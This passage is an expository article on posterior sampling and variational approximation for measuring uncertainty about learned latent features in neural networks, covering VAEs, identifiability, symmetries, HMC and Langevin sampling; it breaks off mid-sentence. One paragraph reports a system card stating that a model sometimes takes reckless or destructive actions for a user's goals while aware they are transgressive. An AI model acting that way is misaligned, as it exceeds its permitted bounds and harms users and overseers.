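# Posterior sampling and variational approximation for uncertainty about learned latent features

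## What it means to be uncertain about a learned feature

Posterior sampling and variational approximation are the two main ways to compute a probability distribution over quantities that can't be observed directly. Statisticians have long used them on models with hidden parts, such as those that sort measurements into unlabelled clusters. Neural networks raise the same problem on a larger scale. A network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into successive layers of numbers called activations, and researchers interpret some directions among those numbers as features. One direction might track whether a sentence is ambiguous, another whether a person's name is familiar from training. These features emerge from training, and no list of their correct values exists. A report that a feature is strongly present on some input is therefore an estimate, and researchers should be able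 to state its error.

Bayesian inference expresses that error as a distribution over the possible values. Sen, Papamarkou and Dunson (2020), in *Bayesian neural networks and dimensionality reduction*, tried to compute this distribution for small neural networks by sampling, because they considered the uncertainty estimates from commonly used, faster approximations inaccurate. Even in their main simulation, which used only 640 noisy points on a sphere and a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, the sampler moved slowly through the possible answers, partly because many different settings of the network fit the data equally well. Constraining the network helped considerably but did not eliminate the problem.

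### Latent variables, encoders and decoders

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity, one value per input, that a model uses to explain the observed data. Call the observation x and the latent variable z. A Bayesian model of the two needs a prior, p(z), which describes how plausible each value of z is before anyone has looked at x. It also needs a likelihood, p(x | z), which gives the probability of each observation for a given z. Bayes' rule then yields the posterior, the distribution over z after taking x into account:

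p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x)

The denominator, called the evidence or marginal likelihood, averages the likelihood over every possible value of z: p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz. The posterior can also be used to calculate a predictive density, the distribution of a new observation averaged over whatever remains unknown. Salimans, Kingma and Welling (2015), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo and Variational Inference*, call this "a very simple recipe for learning from data" but note that the computation is often intractable. The evidence integral is usually the cause.

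The standard example in deep learning is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). It has two networks, a decoder and an encoder. The decoder maps a latent value z to a distribution over data, which gives the likelihood. For black-and-white images, z might be a short vector with a standard Gaussian prior, and the decoder converts each z into the probability that each pixel is white. The encoder maps an image to a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of z, and these define a Gaussian that approximates the true posterior. The VAE's encoder therefore returns a distribution over plausible latent points, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's encoder returns a single point, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains in detail.

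Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together. Afterwards, the same encoder produces the approximate posterior for every input, which is called amortised inference. Older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for each data point. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, present the shared encoder as a way to avoid these separate optimisations, since a new input needs only one pass through the encoder.

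### One case with an exact answer

The review *Generative Modeling* (2025) describes the VAE as a nonlinear version of factor analysis, an older technique that models each observation as a weighted sum of latent factors plus noise. Factor analysis has an exact posterior, and an example with one latent variable is enough to show how the model works.

Suppose that z has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, that x = 2z + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and that we observe x = 3. Ignoring the noise and the prior would give z = 1.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, proportional to exp(−z²/2), by the likelihood, proportional to exp(−(3 − 2z)²/2). Adding the exponents gives −(5z² − 12z + 9)/2, and completing the square turns this into −5(z − 1.2)²/2 plus a constant, so the posterior is Gaussian with mean 1.2 and variance 0.2. The prior has pulled the estimate from 1.5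 towards 0, and the observation has cut the variance from 1 to 0.2. A 90% interval for z runs from about 0.46 to 1.94.

A second measurement with the same z and fresh noise has an expected value of 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. This is lower than the first reading of 3 because part of that 3 was probably noise. The variance of the second measurement is 1.8, of which 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 comes from uncertainty about z and 1 comes from the new noise. A measurement of a different input, with its own z, has mean 0 and variance 4 + 1 = 5. The first observation doesn't change this prediction because the coefficient 2 is already known.

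### Three different unknowns

Talk of uncertainty about a feature can refer to any of three things, and each needs its own distribution.

Sometimes the unknown is the feature's value on one input, with the network fixed. In the example this is z, with posterior mean 1.2 and variance 0.2. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2018), in *Variational Inference*, describe such variables as "local" to a data point. A VAE's encoder approximates only this distribution. When the feature is an activation in an ordinary network, fixed weights and a fixed input give the same number on every run, up to rounding. Uncertainty enters only under a model that treats this number as a measurement of something else, such as the amount of a latent factor that, together with other factors and some noise, produced the activations, and a posterior requires such a model.

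The weights that define the feature are also unknown. In a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, these weights are the dictionary. In the example, the only such weight is the coefficient 2, which a real analyst would have to estimate. Suppose that, given the data, the coefficient were equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5. With 1.5, the posterior for z has mean 1.38 and variance 0.31; with 2.5, it has mean 1.03 and variance 0.14. Averaging over both gives a variance of about 0.25, compared with 0.2 if the analyst assumes the coefficient is exactly 2.

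Sen and colleagues aimed for the joint posterior over the weights and all the latent values, which includes the extra spread from uncertainty about the weights. A standard VAE uses a single set of weights, and they point out that retraining it typically gives quite different latent codes for the same observations. Some of that change is harmless relabelling, because different weights can define exactly the same distribution of data. But the encoder's variance includes none of the change, harmless or not, because the encoder belongs to a single trained model.

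Then there is the next observation. For a network that predicts an output y from an input x after training on data D, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, write its distribution as

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The predictive density averages the predictions under every possible set of weights w, in proportion to each set's posterior probability. Anyone can compare it with the next observation, which is a great practical advantage. No such comparison is available for z, and a good forecast doesn't determine z either. Reversing the sign of the coefficient in the example leaves every prediction about x unchanged but changes the posterior mean of z from 1.2 to −1.2.

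### Features that encode a model's own uncertainty

Some features in language models appear to encode how likely the model's own answer is to be right. Uncertainty about the value of such a feature differs from the uncertainty that the feature encodes.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that these features exist. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They picked 25 questions on which the model put much more probability on its answer than on abstaining, and 25 on which the two probabilities were nearly equal. They computed the difference between the average activations in the two groups, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations while it worked on 500 other questions. The model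 abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. Steering along them could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent facts about ones it did not. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) found directions that separate ambiguous sentences from clear rewrites, but steering along these only weakly changed the model's judgments of ambiguity.

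Each of these directions is an estimate. The one from Kumaran and colleagues rests on 50 questions, and another 50 would have given a somewhat different direction. Its meaning is not entirely settled either. Their analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect on abstention to shifts in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision, so the direction seems to be mostly, but not purely, about confidence. A precise reading of low confidence is a reason to doubt the model's answer, but a wide posterior over the reading is, on its own, only a reason to doubt the reading.

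### Why neural networks allow no such formula

The posterior in the linear example was Gaussian because the exponent was quadratic in z. Even a decoder as simple as z² changes this. If it replaces 2z and x is still 3, the posterior has two equal peaks, near 1.58 and −1.58. Its mean is 0, where the density is about 23 times lower than at the peaks, so a mean and a variance describe it poorly. A real decoder stacks several layers of nonlinear functions, and the evidence integral then generally has no closed form, as *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) explains for the VAE.

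With one latent variable, a computer can still add up the density over a fine grid. With ten variables and 100 grid points for each, the sum has 10²⁰ terms, and a large network has billions of weights. Kingma and Welling note that the numerator of Bayes' rule, the joint density p(x, z), is easy to compute for any particular z. Only the evidence is missing, and dividing the joint density by it would give the posterior. They add that the posterior over a network's weights is also generally intractable. Both of the standard approximations require only the numerator.

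Sampling usually means Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm produces a long sequence of values for the unknowns, each a random modification of the last. Its rules ensure that the long-run share of draws in any region equals that region's posterior probability. A histogram of the draws then approximates the posterior, and any summary, such as the probability that z exceeds some threshold, is an average over draws. The method requires no assumptions about the posterior's shape, and with enough steps it becomes as accurate as desired. But as Salimans and colleagues observe, in practice nobody knows how many steps are enough. If a posterior has two peaks with a deep valley between them, a chain can stay near one peak for its whole run and still appear to have converged.

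Variational approximation replaces sampling with optimisation. It searches a family of convenient distributions, often Gaussians, for the member closest to the posterior by a chosen measure. This tends to be faster than sampling and scales better to large data sets. Blei and colleagues suggest it for a model of a billion text documents, and MCMC for a small data set that took 20 years to collect and calls for precise inferences. However, the result can be no closer to the posterior than the best member of the family, however long the computer runs. Blei and colleagues also warn that the method generally understates the posterior's variance. A single Gaussian fitted to a posterior with two well-separated peaks will often cover one and miss the other. A VAE's encoder is a variational approximation, and Sen and colleagues object to its Gaussian form, among other things, because the true posterior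 can be far from Gaussian.

### Epistemic uncertainty and calibration

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right parameters or model, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. More data reduces only the epistemic part. Gillis and Trappenberg call this division a modelling convention, and the worked example supports them, because variation in z behaves like ignorance for repeat measurements of one input but like noise for a new input. After one reading of an input, uncertainty about z contributes 0.8 to the predictive variance for a repeat reading. Further readings of the same input reduce this contribution, and after ten the variance of z is 1/41, or about 0.02. A new input has a new z, which contributes 4 to the predictive variance however many other inputs have been measured.

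Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. The exact posterior in the example is calibrated as long as the model is right. If we draw many pairs of z and x from the model and compute an interval from each x, 90% of the intervals will contain the corresponding z. But even an exact posterior can be miscalibrated if the model is wrong. If the noise has variance 4 and the analyst still assumes 1, x = 3 still gives an interval from 0.46 to 1.94, but intervals computed this way contain z only about 63% of the time. Calibration alone also doesn't make a posterior useful. An analyst who ignores x and always reports the prior is perfectly calibrated if the prior is right, but the report includes nothing learned from x.

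Researchers can check calibration most easily when they can mark each answer right or wrong, but most latent features have no known correct answers to check against. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which relied on such marking, compared the confidence that language models state in words with the confidence that linear probes, small classifiers trained on activations, extract from the same models. The probes were better calibrated in all three subject areas. A model's output probabilities cannot replace known answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these probabilities as a proxy for internal confidence but warns that they can be miscalibrated and miss some forms of epistemic uncertainty.

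Developers already use readings of internal features in safety assessments. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the results of safety tests, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Such a finding depends on the value of some internal feature, the weights that define the feature, and how researchers interpret it. Sampling or variational approximation could attach an interval to the value. It is harder to decide whether to trust that interval in a safety judgement, which depends first on whether the data determine the value at all.

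## Choosing a quantity the data can determine

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its value. Write θ for everything unknown in a model and P_θ for the distribution of data that θ implies. The model is identifiable if P_θ = P_θ′ only when θ = θ′. Neural networks are almost never identifiable. Their parameter settings fall into equivalence classes, which are groups of settings that imply the same P_θ. But a summary q(θ) is still identifiable if it has the same value for every setting in a class. An analyst who can't learn θ can therefore still learn q, so it is important to choose a q that answers the original question.

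Researchers differ on what to include in θ. Sen and colleagues count the latent value of every input as a parameter, alongside the weights. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, average over the latent values, so θ contains only the decoder and the distribution of z. What the data can determine then depends on the prior on z. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove that the data leave a change of latent coordinates undetermined exactly when some decoder in the model can undo the change and the change is compatible with the prior.

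### Symmetries of a network with latent inputs

In the decoder f(z) = W₂φ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂, φ is a nonlinear function applied to each hidden neuron, and wⱼ is the column of W₁ that multiplies the latent coordinate zⱼ. A symmetry changes the weights and latent values together without changing the output.

| Change to the latent values | Why the output stays the same | Does a fixed standard Gaussian prior on z exclude it? |
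|---|---|---|
| Permutation of coordinates | W₁z = Σ wⱼzⱼ, and a sum doesn't depend on its order | No |
| Sign flip | (−wⱼ)(−zⱼ) = wⱼzⱼ | No |
| Shift by c | W₁(z + c) + (b₁ − W₁c) = W₁z + b₁ | Yes |
| Scaling by 1/s | (s wⱼ)(zⱼ/s) = wⱼzⱼ | Yes, unless s = ±1 |
| Rotation by R | (W₁R⁻¹)(Rz) = W₁z | No |
| Invertible warping A | (f∘A⁻¹)(A(z)) = f(z), if the decoder family contains f∘A⁻¹ | Only if A changes the distribution of z |

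Warping causes the most trouble, because a fixed prior excludes only some of it. For example, if z has two coordinates and a standard Gaussian prior, we can rotate every point about the origin by an angle of 30° × (r² − 1), where r is its distance from the origin. Each circle around the origin rotates rigidly, so the Gaussian distribution stays the same. But the point (1, 0) doesn't move and (2, 0) moves to (0, 2), so the distance between them grows from 1 to 2.24. A decoder flexible enough to undo the rotation would fit the data exactly as well as before.

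Hidden neurons also have symmetries. Reordering them, together with their weights, does not change the network's output. With φ = tanh, as in the network of Sen and colleagues, neither does reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a neuron, because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). Their network has ten hidden neurons, so there are 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings of the weights, before counting any symmetry of the latent coordinates.

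Language models have similar freedom, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes for attention, the component that moves information between positions in a text. Attention scores each pair of positions by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying all keys by an invertible matrix and all queries by its inverse transpose leaves every score unchanged. A single coordinate of a query therefore has no identifiable value, although the score does. Nobody knows whether the current lists of symmetries are complete. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) calls the existence and number of these symmetries open questions.

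### An unknown sign

The one-variable example, with the model x = az + noise and the reading x = 3, shows how a symmetry affects a posterior. If the analyst knows that a is either +2 or −2 and considers both equally likely, the posterior mean of z is 1.2 for a = +2 and −1.2 for a = −2, with a variance of 0.2 in both cases. The reading has the same probability density under both signs, so each sign still has probability one half.

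The combined posterior for z has modes at 1.2 and −1.2, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.44 + 0.2 = 1.64. This exceeds the prior variance of 1, so reporting only the mean and standard deviation would suggest that the data had made z less certain. Yet the product az has mean 2.4 and variance 0.8 under either sign of a. Readings from thousands of other inputs would determine a², because the variance of x is a² + 1, but they would contain no information about the sign of a. Some comparisons between inputs also do not depend on that sign. For example, two inputs with readings of 3 and −3 very probably have latent values of opposite sign.

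If the prior variance of z is also unknown, the data can't determine its scale. A coefficient of 4 and a prior standard deviation of 0.5 imply the same distribution for x as before. The posterior mean of z is then 0.6, and the product of the coefficient and the posterior mean is still 2.4.

### Weight uncertainty that infinite data leave in place

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, works out how much uncertainty of this kind remains in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output max(u, 0) for an input u. The network's inputs are observed, so only the weights are unknown. The data come from a network with M* neurons, none of them redundant, and the analyst fits M neurons with a Gaussian prior on the weights. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number s and dividing its outgoing weight by s also leaves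 its contribution unchanged. Rügamer analyzes the version with the smallest total squared weight, in which the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm, so his results exclude any additional spread from rescaling.

When M = M* and the data are infinite, the posterior shrinks to M! separate points, one for each ordering of the neurons. With five neurons, there are 120 points of equal probability. All 120 define the same function, so the epistemic variance of the predictions is zero. The weights still have positive variance because any of the five neurons could be in any given position in the network.

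Surplus neurons turn the isolated points into continuous surfaces. Suppose k neurons share the role of one true neuron, in proportions c₁, …, c_k that sum to 1. Each has the true neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, multiplied by √cᵢ. Its contribution to the output is then √cᵢ × √cᵢ = cᵢ times the original, and the contributions add up to the whole, so every split fits the data equally well. The squared weights also add up to the original total, so every split has the same prior density. The splits differ only in how much of the surrounding weight space lies close to them. Rügamer shows that this difference gives the proportions a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over shares of a whole, with every parameter equal to (p + 1)/2, where p is the number of inputs.

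With five inputs, the parameter is 3, so if two neurons share a role, the share c of either one follows a Beta(3, 3) distribution, with density 30c²(1 − c)². Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.19. A 90% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, and in roughly a third of posterior draws one of the neurons has more than 70% of the role. The neuron's activation on a given input scales with √c, which has mean 0.69 and standard deviation 0.14. So even with unlimited data, when the function the network computes is known exactly, the posterior standard deviation of this neuron's activation is about 21% of its mean.

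Rügamer tested the theory on simulated data from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons. He fitted networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 neurons to between 64 and 16,384 observations, mostly by MCMC with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a method that uses gradients to propose distant moves. For the five-neuron network, prediction error fell and levelled off as the data grew, while the total variance of the weights across orderings stayed constant and the variance within a single ordering vanished. In wider networks, the observed shares closely followed the predicted Beta distributions for groups of 2 to 14 neurons. The chains rarely switched orderings, so separate chains can give different weights even when their predictions have converged.

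Ignoring this can cause problems in practice. In one experiment, a 20-neuron network learned a second task under a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the first. Redundant neurons inflated the importance estimates about sevenfold, and correcting for them reduced the error on the second task by about 0.125. All of this evidence is strong for the small networks that Rügamer studied, but deeper networks have further symmetries that his theory doesn't include, and another prior could change the Dirichlet result.

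Whole patterns of activation can be ambiguous too. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies the matrix of dot products between a layer's activations on each pair of inputs, which researchers often use to compare networks with each other or with brains. Networks that compute the same function can have nearly uncorrelated matrices, and the range of possible matrices widens as neurons are added, up to a limit. The extra neurons can change the activations without changing the output, because their outgoing weights can be zero or cancel out.

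These results describe which networks exist, but training may favour some over others. Theiss and colleagues also prove that choosing the smallest weights removes such idle neurons and, under further conditions, leaves only one possible matrix. Rügamer's shared neurons are consistent with this, because two neurons with shares c and 1 − c together contribute c + (1 − c) = 1 times the original neuron's dot product for any pair of inputs. Uncertainty about c therefore makes each neuron's activation uncertain without affecting the similarity between two inputs.

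### Explanations that move between weights and latent inputs

In the cases so far, every equivalent setting makes the same predictions. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) reports a more harmful ambiguity in networks that receive an observed input x, such as a patient's blood pressure, and a latent input z, such as the patient's stress level that day. The model assumes that z is independent of x.

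Their simplest network has one neuron, whose output depends only on W(x + z). For any non-zero constant C, replace W by W/C and z by (C − 1)x + Cz. Then

(W/C)(x + (C − 1)x + Cz) = W(x + z)

and the fit to the training data is exactly as good. Take W = 1, x = 4 and z = 0.5, which give 4.5. With C = 0.8, the weight becomes 1.25 and the latent value becomes −0.4, and 1.25 × 3.6 is again 4.5. For a new patient with x = 4, however, nothing is known about z except its prior mean of 0. The original weight predicts 4 and the altered weight predicts 5.

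At the posterior's highest point, the prior favours a wrong setting over the true one. Suppose z has variance 1 and the mean square of x is 4. With C = 0.8, the mean square of the altered latent values is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8, so they lie closer to 0 than the true ones, and the Gaussian prior gives them a higher density. The gain in log density averages 0.1 per observation, or about 100 over 1,000 observations, whereas the prior on W is counted only once. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and for any bounded prior on the weights, the probability that some wrong setting has a higher posterior density than the true one approaches 1 as data accumulate.

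The theorem is about the joint posterior mode, the single combination of weights and latent values with the highest density. A method that averages over the latent values does not necessarily have the same bias. In the one-neuron case, averaging recovers W because the outcomes for a given x centre on Wx where the neuron's output equals its input. Yacoby and colleagues say it is not known whether this holds for such models in general. In their experiments, however, mean-field variational approximations, which treat all the unknowns as independent of one another, often produced latent values that encoded the training data. The models then predicted poorly and gave inaccurate uncertainty estimates.

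Their remedy enforces the assumptions that the altered solutions break. It starts from the weights of an ordinary trained network, with all latent means at 0, so that the weights have to explain the data first. It then adds penalties for dependence between z and x and for mismatch between the fitted latent values and their prior. On all five synthetic and all six real data sets, this gave a higher average log predictive density (the logarithm of the probability density a model gives to held-out data, where higher is better) than the standard fit. It rose from −1.71 to −0.85 on wine-quality data, but only from −0.843 to −0.831 on abalone data. On three of the five synthetic sets, the version without penalties scored the same, so the starting point seems to account for much of the benefit. Yacoby and colleagues present the method as an extension of their analysis and don't consider it ready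 for safety-critical use.

### Posterior collapse

A VAE sometimes returns the prior as its posterior for every input, so its latent values carry no information about the data. Researchers call this posterior collapse and have often blamed the variational approximation or the optimiser. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that the exact posterior collapses if and only if the likelihood, at the fitted weights, is the same for every value of the latent variable z. This follows because the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so it equals the prior exactly when the likelihood is constant in z. In the one-variable model this happens when a = 0.

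Their main example has data from two well-separated clusters and a flexible model with two components, where z says which component produced each point. One best-fitting solution assigns a component to each cluster. In another, both components are identical and each reproduces the entire data set, clusters and all. The two solutions have the same likelihood, but under the identical components every point has a 50% probability of belonging to either. No improvement in the inference method would help, because 50% is the correct posterior for those weights. (An overly restrictive variational family can also cause collapse when the exact posterior is informative.)

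Wang and colleagues avoid exact collapse by building decoders that are injective, meaning that different values of z always give different distributions of data. The decoder 2z is injective, but its sign is still ambiguous. The decoder 0.01z is also injective, but when the prior and noise both have variance 1, the posterior variance of z is 0.9999, which is collapse for practical purposes. Comparing the posterior with the prior is therefore a sensible check for any decoder.

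### Distances between latent points

Reporting an invariant quantity, one that is the same in every equivalent setting, avoids these ambiguities without changing the model. The product az is one example. For a set of latent points, Sen and colleagues chose the pairwise Euclidean distances. Permutations, sign flips, shifts and rotations leave these distances unchanged, and they fixed the scale by giving each column of W₁ unit length. Warping can still change the distances, as in the rotating circles example.

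The decoder maps the latent space to a curved surface in data space, and Syrota and colleagues measure distance along that surface instead. The length of a latent path is the length of the curve it decodes to, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest such curve between them, called a geodesic. If two decoders f_a and f_b produce the same surface, and A translates the coordinates of the first model into those of the second, then f_b(A(z)) = f_a(z). A path and its translation therefore decode to the same curve, so their lengths agree. The proof requires a smooth, injective decoder, which an ordinary VAE may not have.

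They also prove that Euclidean latent distances are identifiable only if the surface is intrinsically flat, as a sheet of paper is even when rolled up. The proof assumes that the decoder induces the Euclidean distance. A narrow decoder family that allowed only rotations, reflections and shifts would also fix Euclidean distances, even on a curved surface, but a flexible neural decoder does not guarantee this. For most VAEs, then, analysts should treat Euclidean distances as unidentified.

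To test the idea, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starts on each of two image collections, handwritten digits and celebrity faces. They measured the distance between the same 100 pairs of test images in every model, then divided the standard deviation across models by the mean. Geodesic distances varied less on both collections (t = −8.64 and −22.33), though some variation remained. The p-values of 1.00 printed beside these statistics are for the hypothesis that geodesic distances vary less, so they don't contradict the result. The face model was not guaranteed to be injective, which suggests that the method can work even when its assumptions are not fully met.

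Computing geodesics is slow because each one is an optimisation problem. In *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025), finding a shortest path took 4 seconds with the Euclidean metric of the latent space, 30 seconds with lengths measured on decoded samples, and a minute with a metric based on differences between the decoder's output distributions. The analyst also has to choose how to measure distance between outputs. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) extends the approach to classifiers, where the result depends on the chosen output layer and metric. A distance also relates two inputs, so it doesn't show whether a particular feature is strongly present on one of them.

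### Constraints, alignment and side information

An analyst who needs the value of a single feature can constrain the model so that only one member of each equivalence class remains. Requiring a > 0 removes the mode at −1.2, and fixing the length of a weight vector removes the scaling symmetry. These constraints are easy to impose in a small model, although constrained posteriors can be harder to sample. They are also conventions, so a positive sign that the analyst imposed is not evidence about the feature. Excluding warping requires much stricter constraints, such as a linear decoder, and the model may then no longer fit the data.

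Alignment relabels the posterior draws after sampling, without changing the model. Rügamer matches neurons between draws by the similarity of their incoming weights, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. The matching becomes unreliable when several neurons have nearly the same direction, as surplus neurons that share a role do. Sparse autoencoder features also differ between training runs, and matching them is a similar problem.

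Careless alignment can also create false confidence. Suppose the reading in the one-variable model is 0.5, so that z has mean 0.2 and variance 0.2 when a = +2. Reversing the signs of both a and z in every draw with a negative a recovers this distribution exactly. If the analyst instead flips every draw with a negative z, all the z values become positive and their mean rises to 0.39. The analyst should therefore align the draws using the weights, never the feature value being estimated.

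Side information can supply facts that the original data lack. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) prove in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that VAEs are unidentifiable when every input has the same prior on z. They obtain identifiable models by letting the prior depend on an additional observed variable, such as the time of a measurement or a video's soundtrack. Sen and colleagues instead used another dimension-reduction method to fix the latent values of fewer than 6% of the points. In the one-variable model, a single label, that z is positive for the input with x = 3, raises the probability that a = +2 from 50% to 99.6%, which nearly settles the sign for every other input. However, someone has to obtain the label, and a wrong one would reverse the sign of every later reading with the same 99.6% confidence.

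## Sampling the posterior and checking that the chains mix

MCMC can compute the posterior of a quantity that the data determine, provided that the chain mixes well enough to cover that posterior.

The simplest sampler is random-walk Metropolis. It adds Gaussian noise to the current value θ to get a proposal θ*, and moves there with probability min{1, p(θ* | data) / p(θ | data)}. Otherwise it stays where it is and records θ again. The evidence cancels in this ratio, so computing the numerator of Bayes' rule is enough. But with many unknowns, nearly every large random step lands where the posterior density is low, so the sampler has to take tiny steps and explores the posterior slowly.

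### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the No-U-Turn Sampler

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient of the log posterior to make longer moves. It treats the current value as a ball rolling on a surface of height U(θ) = −log p(θ, data), so the most plausible values lie at the bottom of valleys. Each iteration has three stages:

1. Draw a random momentum r for each unknown from a standard Gaussian.
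2. Follow the ball for a number of leapfrog steps of size ε. Each step changes the momentum by −(ε/2)U′(θ), moves θ by εr, and then changes the momentum by −(ε/2)U′(θ) again, with the gradient taken at the new θ.
3. Compute the total energy H = U(θ) + r²/2 at both ends of the path, and accept the end point with probability min{1, exp(H_start − H_end)}. Then discard the momentum.

A frictionless ball keeps its total energy, so an exact simulation would accept every move. Leapfrog steps introduce small errors, and the third stage corrects for them.

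In the one-variable example with a known coefficient of 2, the posterior has mean 1.2 and variance 0.2, so U(z) = 5(z − 1.2)²/2 up to a constant. Suppose the sampler starts at z = 1.2 with momentum 1 and a step size of 0.2. Three leapfrog steps take z to 1.4, 1.56 and 1.65. The energy rises from 0.5 to 0.525, so the sampler accepts the move with probability 97.5%. A single step of size 1 would take z to 2.2 and raise the energy to 3.625, and the sampler would accept it only 4% of the time.

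The user of plain HMC has to choose the step size and the number of steps. With too few steps, the method is hardly better than a random walk, and with too many, the ball rolls back to where it came from. In the example, it has already begun to return by the fourth step, which leaves z at about 1.65 with a momentum of −0.23. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which Matthew Hoffman and Andrew Gelman published in 2014, chooses the path length automatically. It extends the path forwards or backwards in time, doubling it each time, until one end starts to move back towards the other. It then picks a point on the path by a rule that preserves the posterior. Common implementations also tune the step size during a warm-up phase, whose draws the analyst discards. In Rügamer's experiments, NUTS had 1,000 warm-up iterations to reach an average acceptance rate of 80%.

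Neither method is good at moving between separate peaks. With the decoder z² and x = 3, the posterior has peaks near 1.58 and −1.58, and its density is about 23 times lower at 0. A ball that starts at one peak needs a momentum above 2.5 to reach the other, which happens in about 1.2% of draws. If the noise variance were 0.25 instead of 1, it would need a momentum above 5.75, which happens in about one draw in 100 million. More precise data therefore make it harder to move between the peaks. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (Yao, Vehtari and Gelman, 2020) cites a result that even an optimally tuned HMC sampler mixes as poorly as random-walk Metropolis on a density with two peaks.

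### Langevin dynamics and its bias

Every leapfrog step requires a gradient over the whole data set, which is expensive for a large network. Langevin dynamics is a cheaper relative of HMC that takes one gradient step at a time and adds noise:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + s ∇log p(θₜ | data) + √(2s) ξₜ

Here s is the step size and ξₜ is standard Gaussian noise. Without the noise, this would be ordinary gradient ascent to the nearest peak. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, also replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a random batch of n of the N observations:

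θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + s [∇log p(θₜ) + (N/n) Σ ∇log p(xᵢ | θₜ)] + √(2s) ξₜ

The sum runs over the batch, and the factor N/n scales it up to the size of the full data set. The computation per update then depends on n, not N.

SGLD usually omits the accept-or-reject stage, so nothing corrects its errors. Suppose a weight has the same Gaussian posterior as z in the example, with variance 0.2. Even with exact gradients, the Langevin update settles on a variance of 0.2/(1 − 2.5s), which is 0.267 for s = 0.1. If the random choice of batch adds an error with variance 10 to each gradient, the variance rises to 0.4, and intervals are about 41% too wide. With s = 0.01, the variance falls to 0.215, but the chain moves much more slowly and so needs more computing time. Theory suggests that this tradeoff is unavoidable. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and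 colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, cites an analysis showing that some batch schemes give inexact answers and that batches can't greatly speed up convergence.

Some researchers accept samples much further from the posterior. In *Learning Multi-layer Latent Variable Model via Variational Optimization of Short Run MCMC*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2019) replace a VAE's encoder with a short Langevin chain, typically of 25 steps, that starts from the prior. They choose the step size that brings the end points closest to the posterior on average, and describe the method as a middle ground between MCMC and variational inference. It gave better reconstructions and generated images than a VAE. These results are evidence about the decoder, but a short chain can still give the wrong latent values. In the one-variable example, 25 steps of size 0.01 from the prior end with an average z of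 0.87 instead of 1.2. Steps of size 0.1 get the average right but the variance wrong, at 0.267.

### Traceplots, effective sample size and R-hat

A traceplot shows the value of one quantity at each iteration of a chain. A chain that mixes well gives a fuzzy horizontal band with no trend. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, illustrate two kinds of failure. In one, two chains each look stable but lie in different places, which is visible only when they are plotted together. In the other, two chains cover the same range but are both still drifting, which is visible only when the analyst looks at each chain over time. Vehtari and colleagues recommend replacing traceplots with rank plots, which rank all the draws together and show a histogram of the ranks for each chain. If the chains agree, all the histograms are roughly flat.

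Successive draws resemble each other, so 10,000 draws contain less information than 10,000 independent ones. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would estimate the posterior mean equally well. For a single chain of N draws it is

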